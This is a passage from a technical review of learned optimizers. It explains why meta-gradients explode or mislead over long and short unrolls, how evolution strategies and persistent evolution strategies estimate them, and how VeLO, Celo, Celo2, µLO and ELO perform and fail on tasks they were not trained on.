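The one-weight optimizer that subtracts α∇f shows how large the shortcut's error can be. On f(θ) = θ²/2 with θ(0) = 1, two steps give θ(2) = (1 − α)², whose exact derivative with respect to α is −2(1 − α). The shortcut treats the gradients as constants, so it gives minus their sum, −(2 − α). At α = 0.1 the exact value is −1.8 and the shortcut gives −1.9. At α = 1.5 the exact value is 1 and the shortcut gives −0.5. If only the final loss counts, the shortcut then increases α, although the best value is 1. If the losses after both steps count, the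 sign is correct here, because the derivative for the first step is exact and outweighs the error in the second. The shortcut therefore does little harm while steps are small relative to the curvature, but it can change α in the wrong direction once the optimizer overshoots.

Designers still use partial versions of this approximation. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* describes an optimizer whose network takes summary statistics of past gradients as input. Meta-training treats those statistics as constants but backpropagates through everything else, including the parameter updates.

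### Which losses should count?

Suppose one optimizer produces the losses 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 over four steps, and another produces 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The first has the lower average loss (0.425 against 0.6), but the second has the lower final loss (0.2 against 0.4). Most users care about the model they end up with, which is a reason to train a learned optimizer on the final loss.

Andrychowicz and colleagues weighted the loss at every step equally because counting only the final loss would give most unrolls a meta-gradient of zero. In a 100-step run split into 20-step unrolls, for example, only the last unroll would contribute. A designer can still target the final loss by training each unroll on the change in loss within it, since these changes add up to the final loss minus the starting loss.

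In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a much larger learned optimizer to minimize the final loss, and found that this gave lower losses at the end of training than minimizing the average loss. This meant running every practice task to completion for each estimate of the meta-gradient, which is far less efficient than cutting runs into pieces, and the resulting loss curves can look odd before the end. *Celo2* uses the average loss and still reports strong final results, so the average may be a good enough substitute for the final loss when the optimizer's design is otherwise sound.

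A designer can also score the model on held-out data. Scoring it on the training batches rewards the optimizer for fitting those batches, which may well lead to overfitting.

### Why long unrolls break the meta-gradient

Take one parameter with loss f(θ) = λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature, and gradient descent with step size α. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − αλ, so

θ(T) = (1 − αλ)^T θ(0) and dθ(T)/dα = −Tλ(1 − αλ)^(T−1) θ(0)

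If αλ = 2.1, each step multiplies θ by −1.1. The derivative is about 122 times λθ(0) in size after 20 steps, and about 1.25 million times after 100. If αλ = 1.9, the multiplier is −0.9 and the derivative after 100 steps is only 0.003 times λθ(0). A small change in step size can therefore take the meta-gradient from nearly zero to an enormous value. That value is correct, but it comes from a cliff in the meta-loss, and a meta-update with an ordinary learning rate would move α far from its current value.

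Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) derived the same result for models with many parameters in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*. The multiplier becomes a matrix, the identity minus α times the Hessian, and the meta-gradient contains the product of these matrices over the whole run. The meta-gradient can therefore grow exponentially if the steps overshoot in even one direction.

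Training is also hard because the final loss can change abruptly with the optimizer's parameters. Metz and colleagues minimized f(θ) = (θ − 4)(θ − 3)θ² from θ = −1.2, using momentum with different values of β. Low values of β left θ in the shallow valley at 0. Slightly higher values carried it into the deeper valley near 3.5, and still higher ones made it swing between the two before it settled. Plotted against β, the final loss has near-vertical jumps where the outcome changes, and the jumps get sharper as the run gets longer. At such a jump, the slope gives almost no information about which β is best.

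Real networks behave similarly. The same team trained a two-layer network with Adam for 40 steps, using learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and identical random draws. The training paths began close together but separated and produced very different models, although the largest learning rate was only 1% above the smallest. Many designers respond by clipping the meta-gradient, but clipping can't correct a misleading direction.

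### Why short unrolls mislead

One remedy is to backpropagate through fewer steps. In truncated backpropagation, which Andrychowicz and colleagues used, the run continues from one unroll to the next, but the meta-gradient for each unroll treats the starting θ and h as constants. A 20-step unroll needs a fifth of the memory of a 100-step one and gives five updates of φ per 100-step run instead of one. However, the meta-gradient leaves out any effect that the optimizer's early updates to θ have on losses more than 20 steps later, an error called truncation bias.

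Metz and colleagues measured the effect of truncating unrolls by meta-training only Adam's learning rate for a small network on MNIST. They started from 0.001, close to the best value, and ran 10,000 training steps per run. Meta-training with unrolls of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised the learning rate and improved the loss, while short unrolls lowered the learning rate and made the loss worse. Summed over a run, the truncated meta-gradients were anticorrelated with the true one, so on average they pointed the wrong way.

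A related error occurs when the run is too short. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that judging an optimizer over few steps favors step sizes that are much too small. A two-parameter example similar to theirs shows why.

Suppose θ₁ has curvature 1 and starts at its minimum, 0. Its gradients are noisy, as if the minimum moved randomly with variance 1. Suppose θ₂ has curvature 0.01, no noise and a starting value of 10. The loss starts 0.5 above its minimum, all of it due to θ₂. Each step disturbs θ₁ by an amount that grows with α and moves θ₂ slightly closer to 0. The disturbance to θ₁ raises the loss immediately but soon levels off, while the improvement from θ₂ takes hundreds of steps to build up.

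| Step size α | How it was chosen | Expected excess loss after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Best after 1 step | 0.47 |
| 0.015 | Best after 20 steps | 0.46 |
| 0.35 | Best after 300 steps | 0.17 |
| 0.5 for 280 steps, then 0.1 | By hand | 0.06 |

Looking 20 steps ahead instead of one hardly changes the choice. The best plan in the table keeps α high for most of the run, which moves θ₂ but leaves θ₁ noisy, then reduces α so that θ₁ settles. A short unroll would penalize the early noise and end before α is reduced.

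Wu and colleagues proved that the conflict requires both noise and unequal curvature. Without noise, choosing the learning rate and momentum greedily, one step at a time, is optimal for a quadratic loss. With noise but the same curvature and noise level in every direction, the greedy learning rate is still optimal for gradient descent without momentum. Neural-network training usually has both noise and very unequal curvatures. On a noisy quadratic with 1,000 parameters, a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best constant settings and 63.86 for the greedy schedule.

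They found the same pattern when training a small network on MNIST. At step 20,000, the training loss was more than a thousand times as large with a learning-rate schedule fitted to runs of 100 steps as with one fitted to all 20,000. Removing the noise by using a single batch for the whole look-ahead caused the opposite problem, with learning rates so large that training became unstable.

These experiments adjusted only a learning rate and momentum, not a whole network. Wu and colleagues argue that a learned optimizer can encode a schedule without having an explicit learning rate, and so can suffer from the same bias. That seems right, though the strength of the bias must depend on the design. The October 2026 optimizer from *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* was trained with 20-step unrolls, runs of 160 steps and at most 64 updates of φ,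 which took 0.87 GPU-hours. It nevertheless trained a small language model for 250,000 steps to a lower loss than Adam at its default settings (3.54 against 3.74), and roughly matched Adam on another. Its network can only choose how to mix averages of past gradients and what number between 0 and 2 to multiply the result by. This restriction probably makes it harder for the optimizer to learn rules that help only in the short term.

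### Smoothing the meta-loss

Metz and colleagues addressed the cliffs by changing what meta-training minimizes. Instead of L(φ), they minimized its average over a cloud of nearby optimizers,

L̃(φ) = E[L(φ + ε)]

where ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, with mean 0 and variance σ² = 0.01. Averaging turns a cliff into a slope, much as blurring a photograph softens an edge.

There are two ways to estimate the gradient of L̃ without bias. The first adds a random ε to φ, backpropagates through the unroll, and averages the gradients over several draws. This estimate is precise where the meta-loss is smooth, but a single draw near a cliff can dominate the average. The second, evolution strategies, uses only the loss values, without backpropagating. Its estimate is noisy, but about equally so whether or not the surface has cliffs.

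Metz and colleagues estimated the gradient with both backpropagation and evolution strategies and weighted each estimate in inverse proportion to its measured variance. If the estimates were independent and had variances of 1 and 4, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate would have a variance of 0.8, lower than either alone. In practice, the variance of the backpropagation estimate was about five orders of magnitude smaller than that of evolution strategies early in meta-training and about twenty orders larger later, so the weighting gradually shifted from backpropagation to evolution strategies.

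Their optimizer was a small network with one hidden layer of 32 units and about 1,000 weights. The optimizees were three-layer convolutional networks that classified photographs from ten randomly chosen categories. The unroll grew from 50 to 10,000 steps over the course of 5,000 updates of φ, since short unrolls take little compute and are good enough at the start. On categories not used in meta-training, the optimizer trained these networks faster than Adam, RMSProp and momentum in wall-clock time as well as in number of steps. On most of 100 test tasks, it also beat a version of Adam whose eight constants the team had tuned by trying more than 2,000 combinations.

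The team reported that it was the first learned optimizer to do so well on wall-clock time. However, the test suited it, because an optimizer's own arithmetic adds relatively little time when the optimizee is convolutional. All the optimizees also had the same architecture.

The team then removed parts of the method one at a time. Using only one of the two gradient estimators made results worse or less stable. Fixed unrolls of 10 or 100 steps gave poor optimizers, and fixed unrolls of 1,000 steps gave very variable ones. Even the full method gave noticeably different optimizers depending on the random starting values of φ, and the team kept the best.

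### Evolution strategies, step by step

Evolution strategies estimate a slope by trying nearby points. The usual version, with paired trials, works like this:

1. Draw a random change ε for all the optimizer's weights, with variance σ² for each.
2. Train the optimizee with φ + ε and record the meta-loss L₊.
3. Train it again from the same start with φ − ε and record L₋.
4. Compute ε(L₊ − L₋)/(2σ²), and average this over many draws of ε.

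For an optimizer with a single weight φ and meta-loss L(φ) = φ², the true slope at φ = 1 is 2. With σ = 0.1, a random draw of ε = 0.1 gives an estimate of exactly 2, ε = 0.2 gives 8, and ε = 0.05 gives 0.5. The estimates average 2 over all draws, but a single estimate can be far off.

In exchange, the method doesn't need to store intermediate values, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the run. Its trials can run on separate machines. The method also works for scores that have no useful gradient, such as the percentage of images classified correctly. Metz, Harrison and colleagues chose it for VeLO because of its memory use and smoothing, and applied it to complete runs, which took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

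Most groups lack the compute for complete runs, so they apply evolution strategies to short unrolls, which reintroduces truncation bias. All trials in an unroll start from the same θ, which was produced by the unperturbed φ, so the trials don't measure how changing φ in one unroll affects the losses in later ones.

### Keeping the changes from one unroll to the next

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a cheap way to remove this bias. Each trial keeps its own copy of θ and h for the whole run, along with a running total ξ of all the random changes it has received. For every unroll of K steps, the method does the following:

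1. Draw a new ε for each trial, again in pairs of opposite sign.
2. Continue the trial from its own θ for K steps, using φ + ε, and record the loss.
3. Add ε to that trial's total ξ.
4. Multiply the loss by ξ instead of ε, average over the trials, divide by σ², and update φ.

The total is needed because the loss in the third unroll depends on the changes made in the first and second as well as the third. For example, suppose one weight has the values φ₁ and φ₂ in two successive unrolls, and the losses are φ₁ in the first and φ₂ − 3φ₁ in the second. Raising the weight by 1 in either unroll adds 1 to that unroll's loss, but raising it in the first also lowers the second loss by 3, so the true slope is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Truncated evolution strategies omit this delayed effect and give 2, which moves the weight the wrong way. The persistent version multiplies the second loss by ε₁ + ε₂, the sum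 of the changes to the weight, which gives 1 − 3 = −2 on average. Adding the 1 from the first unroll gives the correct slope of −1.

Vicol and colleagues tested persistent evolution strategies on a one-parameter problem designed so that short unrolls give a slope of the wrong sign. Truncated backpropagation failed with unrolls of 1 and 10 steps but moved in the right direction with 100. Their method, with 1,000 trials, nearly matched an exact calculation.

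They also meta-trained a small learned optimizer on runs of 1,000 steps, split into unrolls of only four steps. It reached lower losses than one trained with truncated evolution strategies and depended less on the starting values of φ.

The drawback of the method is noise, since ξ grows during the run. When Vicol and colleagues tested it on a small language model, cutting the text into more and more pieces first lowered the variance, then raised it in proportion to the number of pieces. Adding the backpropagated gradient of the latest unroll reduced the variance 10- to 100-fold.

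The guarantee also assumes that φ stays fixed during a run. In practice φ changes after every unroll, so the current θ comes partly from older versions of the optimizer. Vicol and colleagues call this hysteresis and recommend small updates of φ to limit it.

### More practice on the later steps

*Celo2* uses this method with unrolls of 50 steps. Every run starts from an untrained model and lasts between 100 and 2,000 steps. The length is sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half of the runs end before step 450. The optimizer is therefore trained repeatedly on the first few hundred steps and never on steps past 2,000, although real training takes tens of thousands.

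*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) moves some of that computing to later steps. Its method, ELO, saves partly trained optimizees in a buffer, along with their optimizer states and the totals ξ. A new run starts from a saved optimizee with probability 0.8, favoring points where the optimizer has been doing badly, and otherwise starts from scratch. The longest training run an optimizee accumulated this way was 5,153 steps when that probability was 0.1, and 91,221 when it was 0.9.

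Using the buffer alone made meta-gradients much larger and noisier, and the resulting optimizers transferred poorly to language models. An optimizer that can't yet produce sensible updates does not benefit from continuing a run it has already spoiled.

ELO therefore begins with imitation. At each step, an established optimizer computes the update it would make in the same situation, and meta-training rewards the learned optimizer for producing a similar one. This is the only training signal at first, and the ordinary meta-loss is introduced later. The comparison scores the update's direction and size separately, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which worked better than a plain squared difference.

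Huang and colleagues chose the expert to suit the learned optimizer. Adam worked best for small_fc, a network of about 2,400 weights that updates each parameter separately. Muon worked best for Celo2, which processes the update to each weight matrix as a whole. Muon is a hand-designed rule from 2024 that also processes whole matrices, to even out the update across directions. Imitation improved the results substantially without the buffer, and the buffer improved them further, by an amount that grew as training went on.

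They then trained two standard image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The hand-designed baseline was AdamW, which is Adam with a term that steadily shrinks the weights.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| small_fc | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc, older method with imitation and no buffer | 71.9% | 67.7% |
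| small_fc with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO fixed small_fc, which had failed badly on the transformer. Celo2 was already competitive and gained only 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points. Training on later steps seems to help most when an optimizer's design does little to keep it stable.

Celo2 with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon remained ahead at 1.3 billion. The two wins are weaker evidence than the ImageNet results because Huang and colleagues had used the same two models to make design choices. They chose the experts based on results from the smaller model and the probability of 0.8 based on results from the larger one, although a probability of 0.1 had given the lowest loss on their separate evaluation task.

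Meta-training with ELO still took under seven hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. ELO raised the time from 3 hours 14 minutes to 4 hours 23 minutes for small_fc, and from 5 hours 11 minutes to 6 hours 25 minutes for Celo2.

### What remains unsolved

Noise still limits the size of the optimizer. Vicol and colleagues derived variance formulas whose main terms grow in proportion to the number of weights in φ. This favors small networks such as small_fc, or a compute budget like VeLO's. Backpropagation handles larger optimizers more easily, but the designer again has to choose between cliffs and truncation bias.

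No one has shown how to learn the learning-rate schedule without heavy computation, and the schedule is where short-horizon bias causes harm. *Celo2* avoids the problem by rescaling every update to a standard size and leaving the learning rate and its schedule to the user. The paper attributes the failure of its predecessor, Celo, on large tasks to Celo's learned schedule. Huang and colleagues keep this arrangement, and they tried seven learning rates for each learned optimizer. The arrangement is sensible, but it brings back some of the tuning that learned optimizers were meant to remove.

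The buffer may also worsen hysteresis. Huang and colleagues prove that restarting from saved optimizees adds no bias if the whole state is saved, but their proof, like the original, assumes a fixed φ. A saved optimizee may have been trained by a version of the optimizer many updates old, and so reflect mistakes that the current version would no longer make.

Longer runs don't make the practice tasks more varied, either. ELO and *Celo2* both meta-train on four tiny image-classification problems. Huang and colleagues report that their optimizers adapt less well to changes in model size than strong hand-designed ones do. They believe much larger meta-training will be needed, which they lacked the resources to try.

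## Do learned optimizers work on tasks they were not trained on?

Many learned optimizers now do, but success depends on how the new task differs from those used in meta-training. The model may have a different architecture, learn from different data, have far more parameters, or train for far longer. Success in any of these cases is called meta-generalization, and an optimizer can succeed in one but fail in another. The 2016 LSTM optimizer worked on a digit classifier with twice as many hidden units as the one it was trained on, but failed when the units were changed to ReLU. When Lv and colleagues ran it for 10,000 steps, the loss rose even on the task it was trained on.

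### A repair from 2017

Lv and colleagues built RNNprop around the two changes that had fixed the ReLU failure. They randomly scaled the training problems, by factors from about 0.05 to 20, and rescaled the optimizer's inputs using Adam's running averages. RNNprop keeps the two-layer LSTM but feeds it Adam's m̂/√v̂ and the current gradient divided by √v̂. The LSTM's output passes through tanh and is multiplied by 0.1, so no parameter can move by more than 0.1 in a step.

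RNNprop did somewhat worse than the 2016 optimizer on the task it was trained on, but much better on other tasks. After 100 steps on the sigmoid classifier, its loss was 0.29, against 0.24 for the 2016 optimizer and 0.31 for Adam. On a small LSTM that had to continue a noisy sine wave, RNNprop reached a loss of 0.55, close to the best hand-designed optimizer (0.54), while the 2016 optimizer ended at 26.43. On three convolutional networks, RNNprop beat every hand-designed optimizer on one and lost only to the best one on the other two. The 2016 optimizer, meta-trained on the digit classifier alone, failed on all three.

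Performance on longer runs improved too, though less. RNNprop was trained on runs of 100 steps. At 2,000 steps it matched hand-designed optimizers whose learning rates Lv and colleagues had tuned for that length. At 10,000 steps its loss was still falling, but the best hand-designed rules had overtaken it. Adam did so only with a learning rate between 0.004 and 0.01, a narrow range, while RNNprop had no tuning. The optimizees were all tiny by present standards, so the experiments did not show whether RNNprop works on larger ones.

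### VeLO: 4,000 TPU-months of practice

The next step was to meta-train on a very wide variety of tasks, which Metz and colleagues at Google did in 2022 with VeLO ("versatile learned optimizer"). They needed a design with more capacity than RNNprop's that would still take little compute to run on large models.

Their solution puts most of the computation where there is least to do. A weight tensor is one block of a model's parameters, such as the weight matrix of a layer. A model with tens of millions of parameters may have only a few hundred tensors. VeLO runs an LSTM with 512 hidden units once per tensor. All the copies share the weights φ, but each has its own state. At every step, the LSTM for a tensor receives

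- the mean and variance of the tensor's parameter values
- summaries of the running averages that Adam also uses
- the current training loss
- the fraction of the planned training run that is already complete.

The LSTM sets the weights of a second, very small network, with two hidden layers of four units each. That network then computes the update for each parameter in the tensor. A network that produces another network's weights is called a hypernetwork. According to Moudgil and colleagues, VeLO produces the weights by combining small networks from a stored bank of 256. To share information, each LSTM outputs a list of numbers, VeLO takes the largest value in each position across all tensors, and every LSTM receives the result.

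This design lets VeLO update a tensor differently depending on how its training is going, which a fixed coordinatewise rule can't do. The compute-heavy LSTM runs a few hundred times per step instead of millions.

To train the optimizer, the team generated random tasks by drawing a type of model, a dataset, a loss function, a width, a depth and an activation function. The models included convolutional networks, transformers, recurrent networks, autoencoders and even other learned optimizers. The team also made some tasks artificially harder, with complications such as low numerical precision or delayed gradients. Since large losses produce large meta-gradients, the team rescaled each task's meta-gradient to the same length before averaging. They started with small models and short runs, then moved to larger models and longer runs.

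Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips. It used about 4,000 TPU-months in total, which *Celo2* estimates is roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

The main test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. Fifteen hand-designed optimizers each ran with 15 learning rates per task. NAdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay and a look-ahead form of momentum, ran with 1,000 random settings of all its constants. VeLO ran once per task, without tuning.

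VeLO beat all 15 optimizers on every task, and beat NAdamW with its 1,000 attempts on more than 85% of them. Metz and colleagues expressed the gain as the number of steps Adam, with its best learning rate, would need to match the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. Adam needed more than four times as many steps on about half the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on more than 14% of them.

Those ratios can be misleading because loss curves flatten late in training, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in steps. If the loss after t steps is proportional to t^(−0.1), for example, training four times as long lowers it by only 13%. The team also described the 83 tasks as similar to those in meta-training, and the comparison used training loss. Still, beating 1,000 attempts with a single run is a strong result, and no earlier learned optimizer had come close to it.

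VeLO also did well on several kinds of model that were not used in meta-training. It matched a tuned Adam on a 200-million-parameter transformer that played 46 Atari games, and it did better than the usual optimizer on object detection. On a network that predicted the energies of crystals, 46,000 steps of VeLO beat 184,000 steps of the optimizer then in use.

### Where VeLO failed by its makers' account

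Metz and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to failures, which fall along the same lines as the gaps above.

Model size was the clearest limit on VeLO's generalization. VeLO matched or beat Adam on mid-sized image transformers but did worse on the largest, which had 650 million parameters. On a language model with 100 million parameters, it diverged in many runs because the numbers inside the model grew without limit. A small amount of weight decay fixed this but added a setting to tune. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO remained unstable even with weight decay, and it did worse than an untuned Adafactor (a memory-saving relative of Adam) that used a quarter of the batch size. VeLO's performance relative to other optimizers began to drop at around 500 million parameters, and few of the meta-training tasks used models with even 5% as many.

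VeLO also had trouble with long training runs. It was first meta-trained on runs of up to 20,000 steps, then on some of up to 200,000. On the crystal task, it did much better than the baseline for runs of up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps and beyond, it did worse than the baseline, and its final loss was worse than its own loss on shorter runs.

A third failure occurs when VeLO continues training a model that has already been trained. This matters in practice because people often continue training a finished model, for instance to adapt a general language model to a particular job. In meta-training, VeLO always started from random parameters and was given the length of the run in advance. In a test of four ways to continue training on 620 tasks, letting VeLO run past the planned end gave the worst final loss in 52% of cases. Restarting it with a blank state often made the loss spike.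 The best method was to keep its state and give it the new total number of steps. The loss also spiked when VeLO took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained.

The last task was reinforcement learning, in which a simulated four-legged "ant" had to learn to walk. With one standard training method, VeLO produced an ant that walked but earned much less reward than the one trained with Adam, and with another, the ant learned only to stand still.

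### An independent test

A year later, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four tasks from a training-speed benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons: predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying photographs with ResNet-50 (ImageNet), and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG). The team considered these close to VeLO's meta-training tasks. They compared VeLO with Adam, NAdam, NAdamW and two forms of momentum, all with default settings.

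Their first objection concerned the planned number of training steps, which VeLO needs at the start to calculate what fraction of training is complete. Rezk and colleagues ran VeLO with two values, the number of steps that would fill the time limit and 75% of that number, and timed how long each version took to reach a target performance on the training data. On Criteo, the shorter plan reached the target in 6,088 seconds and the longer one never did. On OGBG, the longer plan reached it in 13,215 seconds and the shorter one never did. They concluded that the number is a hyperparameter, a setting someone has to choose for each problem, which contradicts the claim that VeLO needs no tuning.

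Rezk and colleagues are right that the total number of training steps given to VeLO matters, though this seems a weaker point than their others. Anyone who uses a learning-rate schedule has to decide when it ends. The schedules they gave the three Adam variants also needed a total number of steps, which they set to 75% of the benchmark's suggested length. Choosing one number takes much less work than running 1,000 trials of NAdamW. However, because VeLO needs that number in advance, users can't simply run it until they are satisfied.

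The second objection was about quality. Each optimizer ran for the same number of steps, and the table lists the final losses next to the best of the five baselines.

| Task | VeLO, training | Best baseline, training | VeLO, validation | Best baseline, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1229 | 0.1220 (NAdamW) | 0.1240 | 0.1237 (Adam, NAdamW) |
| FastMRI | 0.2804 | 0.2692 (NAdam) | 0.2851 | 0.2850 (Adam) |
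| ImageNet | 0.1046 | 0.0470 (Adam, NAdamW) | 1.5017 | 1.6345 (NAdamW) |
| OGBG | 0.0153 | 0.0165 (Adam) | 0.0522 | 0.0462 (momentum) |

VeLO had the lowest training loss on one task and the lowest validation loss on another. On ImageNet, its training loss was more than twice Adam's. Although the baselines were not tuned, these results are much weaker than VeLO's results on the VeLOdrome benchmark.

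The benchmark scores each optimizer on speed, and a score of 1 means it was the fastest to the target on every task. For training targets within a time limit, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. Adam reached all four targets, and VeLO reached one.

The validation results were quite different. VeLO scored 0.71, NAdamW 0.49 and Adam 0.24, and VeLO reached three of the four targets while Adam reached one. VeLO also had the best ImageNet accuracy among the untuned optimizers, at 72.9% against 71.5% for NAdamW. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this benefit was accidental, because VeLO fits the training data less fully and so overfits less. That is plausible on ImageNet, where Adam drove the training loss close to zero. Even so, a user who cares about held-out data would have done better with VeLO than with default Adam on most of these tasks. A tuned baseline in the paper's appendix reached 77.4%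 on ImageNet, so all the untuned optimizers fell well short of what tuning could achieve.

The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam on six MLCommons tasks, giving Adam 20 tuning trials, and VeLO matched or beat it on five. Only two of the tasks were the same in both studies. On the molecular one, VeLO fell short of Adam in the earlier study but had the lowest training loss in the later one, which suggests that results depend heavily on the details of the protocol. Rezk and colleagues show convincingly that VeLO is not reliably four times faster outside its own benchmark, but four tasks are too few to show that it is no better than Adam in general. Their stronger argument is that the enormous amount of compute used to train VeLO is justified only if it works on new problems.

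### Cheaper practice, and more of it from the same tasks

Since 2022, researchers have mostly stopped trying to make learned optimizers more general by using large amounts of compute for meta-training. The newer optimizers take between one and about a hundred GPU-hours to meta-train, and some keep working for longer than VeLO on large models. This is partly because they keep Adam-like running averages and meta-train only the last stage, which combines those averages. Finding a better way to combine them is easier than discovering momentum from raw gradients.

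A second part is task augmentation, which is similar to the random scaling in RNNprop. Moudgil and colleagues used it in Celo (2025), which they meta-trained in 24 GPU-hours on four small image-classification tasks. Before each practice run, the computer draws a random number τ between 0.001 and 1,000, divides the initial parameters by τ, and multiplies them by τ whenever the model uses them. The model computes the same function at the start but trains differently. If an Adam-like rule moves each stored parameter by 0.0001, the effective parameter moves by 0.01 when τ = 100 and by 0.000001 when τ = 0.01. A single dataset therefore yields tasks that need very different step sizes.

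Celo was meta-trained on four tasks and tested on 17 others, including small language models, image transformers and the meta-training of another learned optimizer. Its score on each task was the final loss of the best tuned Adam run divided by Celo's final loss, so a score above 1 means better than Adam. Averaging the middle half of the scores, to limit the influence of outliers, gave Celo 1.20 with task augmentation and 1.07 without it. A smaller copy of VeLO, meta-trained on the same four tasks with augmentation, scored 1.00.

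They also split training into two stages. The first trains the network that proposes updates. The second freezes that network and trains an LSTM that sets one learning rate for the whole model. Earlier designs learned both together. Training both at once gave a score of 0.89, apparently because the optimizer overfitted the four tasks it was trained on.

The 17 test runs lasted 2,000 steps, the same length as the longest run in meta-training. Celo's results are therefore good evidence about new kinds of task, but they don't show how it performs on longer runs.

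### Why wider networks break an optimizer

Learned optimizers often diverge on networks much wider than those they were trained on. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) use theory to address this problem in *µLO*, where they treat width (the number of units per layer) separately from depth (the number of layers).

An update that is reasonable in a narrow network can be too large in a wide one. A hidden unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. At the start, the weights are random and of size about 1/√n, so the terms mostly cancel and the total stays about the same size for any n. Updates don't cancel like this, because each weight moves in the direction that suits its input. If the inputs are of size 1 and every weight changes by 0.001, the total can change by 1 when n = 1,000 and by 8 when n = 8,000.

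The maximal update parametrization, or µP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, corrects for this. It sets how the initial weights, the outputs of the last layer and the updates scale with width, and it was originally used to transfer a learning rate tuned on a small model to a large one. Thérien and colleagues derived the µP rules for two learned optimizers, small_fc and the VeLO architecture. The main change is to divide the updates of each hidden layer by its number of inputs. They then meta-trained each optimizer on fully connected image classifiers of width 128, 512 and 1,024, in runs of 1,000 steps. Meta-training the µP version of small_fc took 100 GPU-hours.

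One study tested six optimizers on five families of task, including image transformers and language models, at widths of up to 8,192 and for 5,000 steps. It ranked them by training loss, with 1 as the best. On the widest networks, the average final ranks were 1.6 for small_fc with µP, 2.0 for the VeLO architecture with µP, 2.6 for Adam with µP and 3.8 for AdamW. The same two learned optimizers without µP, given equal meta-training, came last at 5.2 and 5.8 and often diverged.

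AdamW was at a disadvantage because Thérien and colleagues tuned it only at width 1,024, though they tried more than 500 settings per task. They note that it wasn't feasible to tune it again at each width. AdamW's best learning rate usually changes with width, so its rank partly reflects a learning rate chosen for a different width. Adam with µP is a fairer comparison, and the learned optimizers led it by a smaller margin, but ranks don't measure how much the losses differed.

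The µP versions also worked in settings the theory doesn't cover. Although they were trained on shallow networks and runs of 1,000 steps, they could handle 16-layer networks and runs of 25,000 steps. On those long runs, the best ordinary version failed to reduce the loss on one task, became unstable on another and diverged after 8,000 steps on a third. The team suspects that µP helps in all these cases by keeping the signals inside the network at a stable size, but hasn't established this.

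### Celo2's normalized updates

*Celo2*, from some of the researchers behind Celo, handles scale more simply. The optimizer divides its network's proposed update for each tensor by that update's root-mean-square size, so every update has a standard size. Errors in the scale of the network's output, which ruined the 2016 optimizer, therefore no longer matter.

For weight matrices, Celo2 adds a step from Muon called orthogonalization. An update matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and in a typical update a few directions dominate. Orthogonalization keeps the directions but makes the amounts of stretching nearly equal, so that directions with small gradients also get a useful update. Like Muon, Celo2 approximates this with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iterations. It uses AdamW for embeddings and one-dimensional parameters.

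Meta-training on Celo's four tiny tasks took 4.5 GPU-hours. The team then removed or changed one ingredient at a time in a simpler version without orthogonalization and compared validation losses on a language model with 30 million parameters.

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| As designed | 3.812 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |
| Four hidden units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
| 32 hidden units per layer | 3.869 |
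| Raw network output, no normalization | 3.961 |
| Normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Network also sets the size of each parameter's update | 3.900 |

Task augmentation matters most. A larger network does slightly worse, contrary to what usually happens in deep learning, perhaps because it overfits the four training tasks. But the team chose the optimizer's settings using this language model, so the optimizer had been indirectly tuned to one language task before the language tests began.

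The larger tests give clearer evidence. Celo2 trained a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3-style model without instability and beat both AdamW and VeLO, although the model was about a million times larger than those in its meta-training. On an image transformer trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as its longest meta-training run, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though only VeLO's meta-training had included image transformers. Celo2 also performed about as well as a tuned AdamW on three Atari games, a kind of task on which VeLO's score stagnated.

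In return, the user has to find a learning rate. The best value for Celo2 was 0.000464 on the 30-million-parameter model, 0.0002 at 124 million and 0.00002 at 1.3 billion. That is a 23-fold drop, so a wrong guess could hurt training badly, and the user rather than the optimizer now has to adjust for model size. Labs that train large models tune a learning rate anyway, so the trade is probably a good one for them. VeLO still comes closer to removing the need for tuning.

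### A head-to-head comparison in October 2026

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* tests several of these optimizers on the same tasks. Its own optimizer mixes averages of past gradients, each taken over a separate stretch of time. With six stretches, these are the latest step, the two before it, the four before those, and so on, covering the last 63 steps. The network chooses a separate mix for each group of up to 256 parameters.

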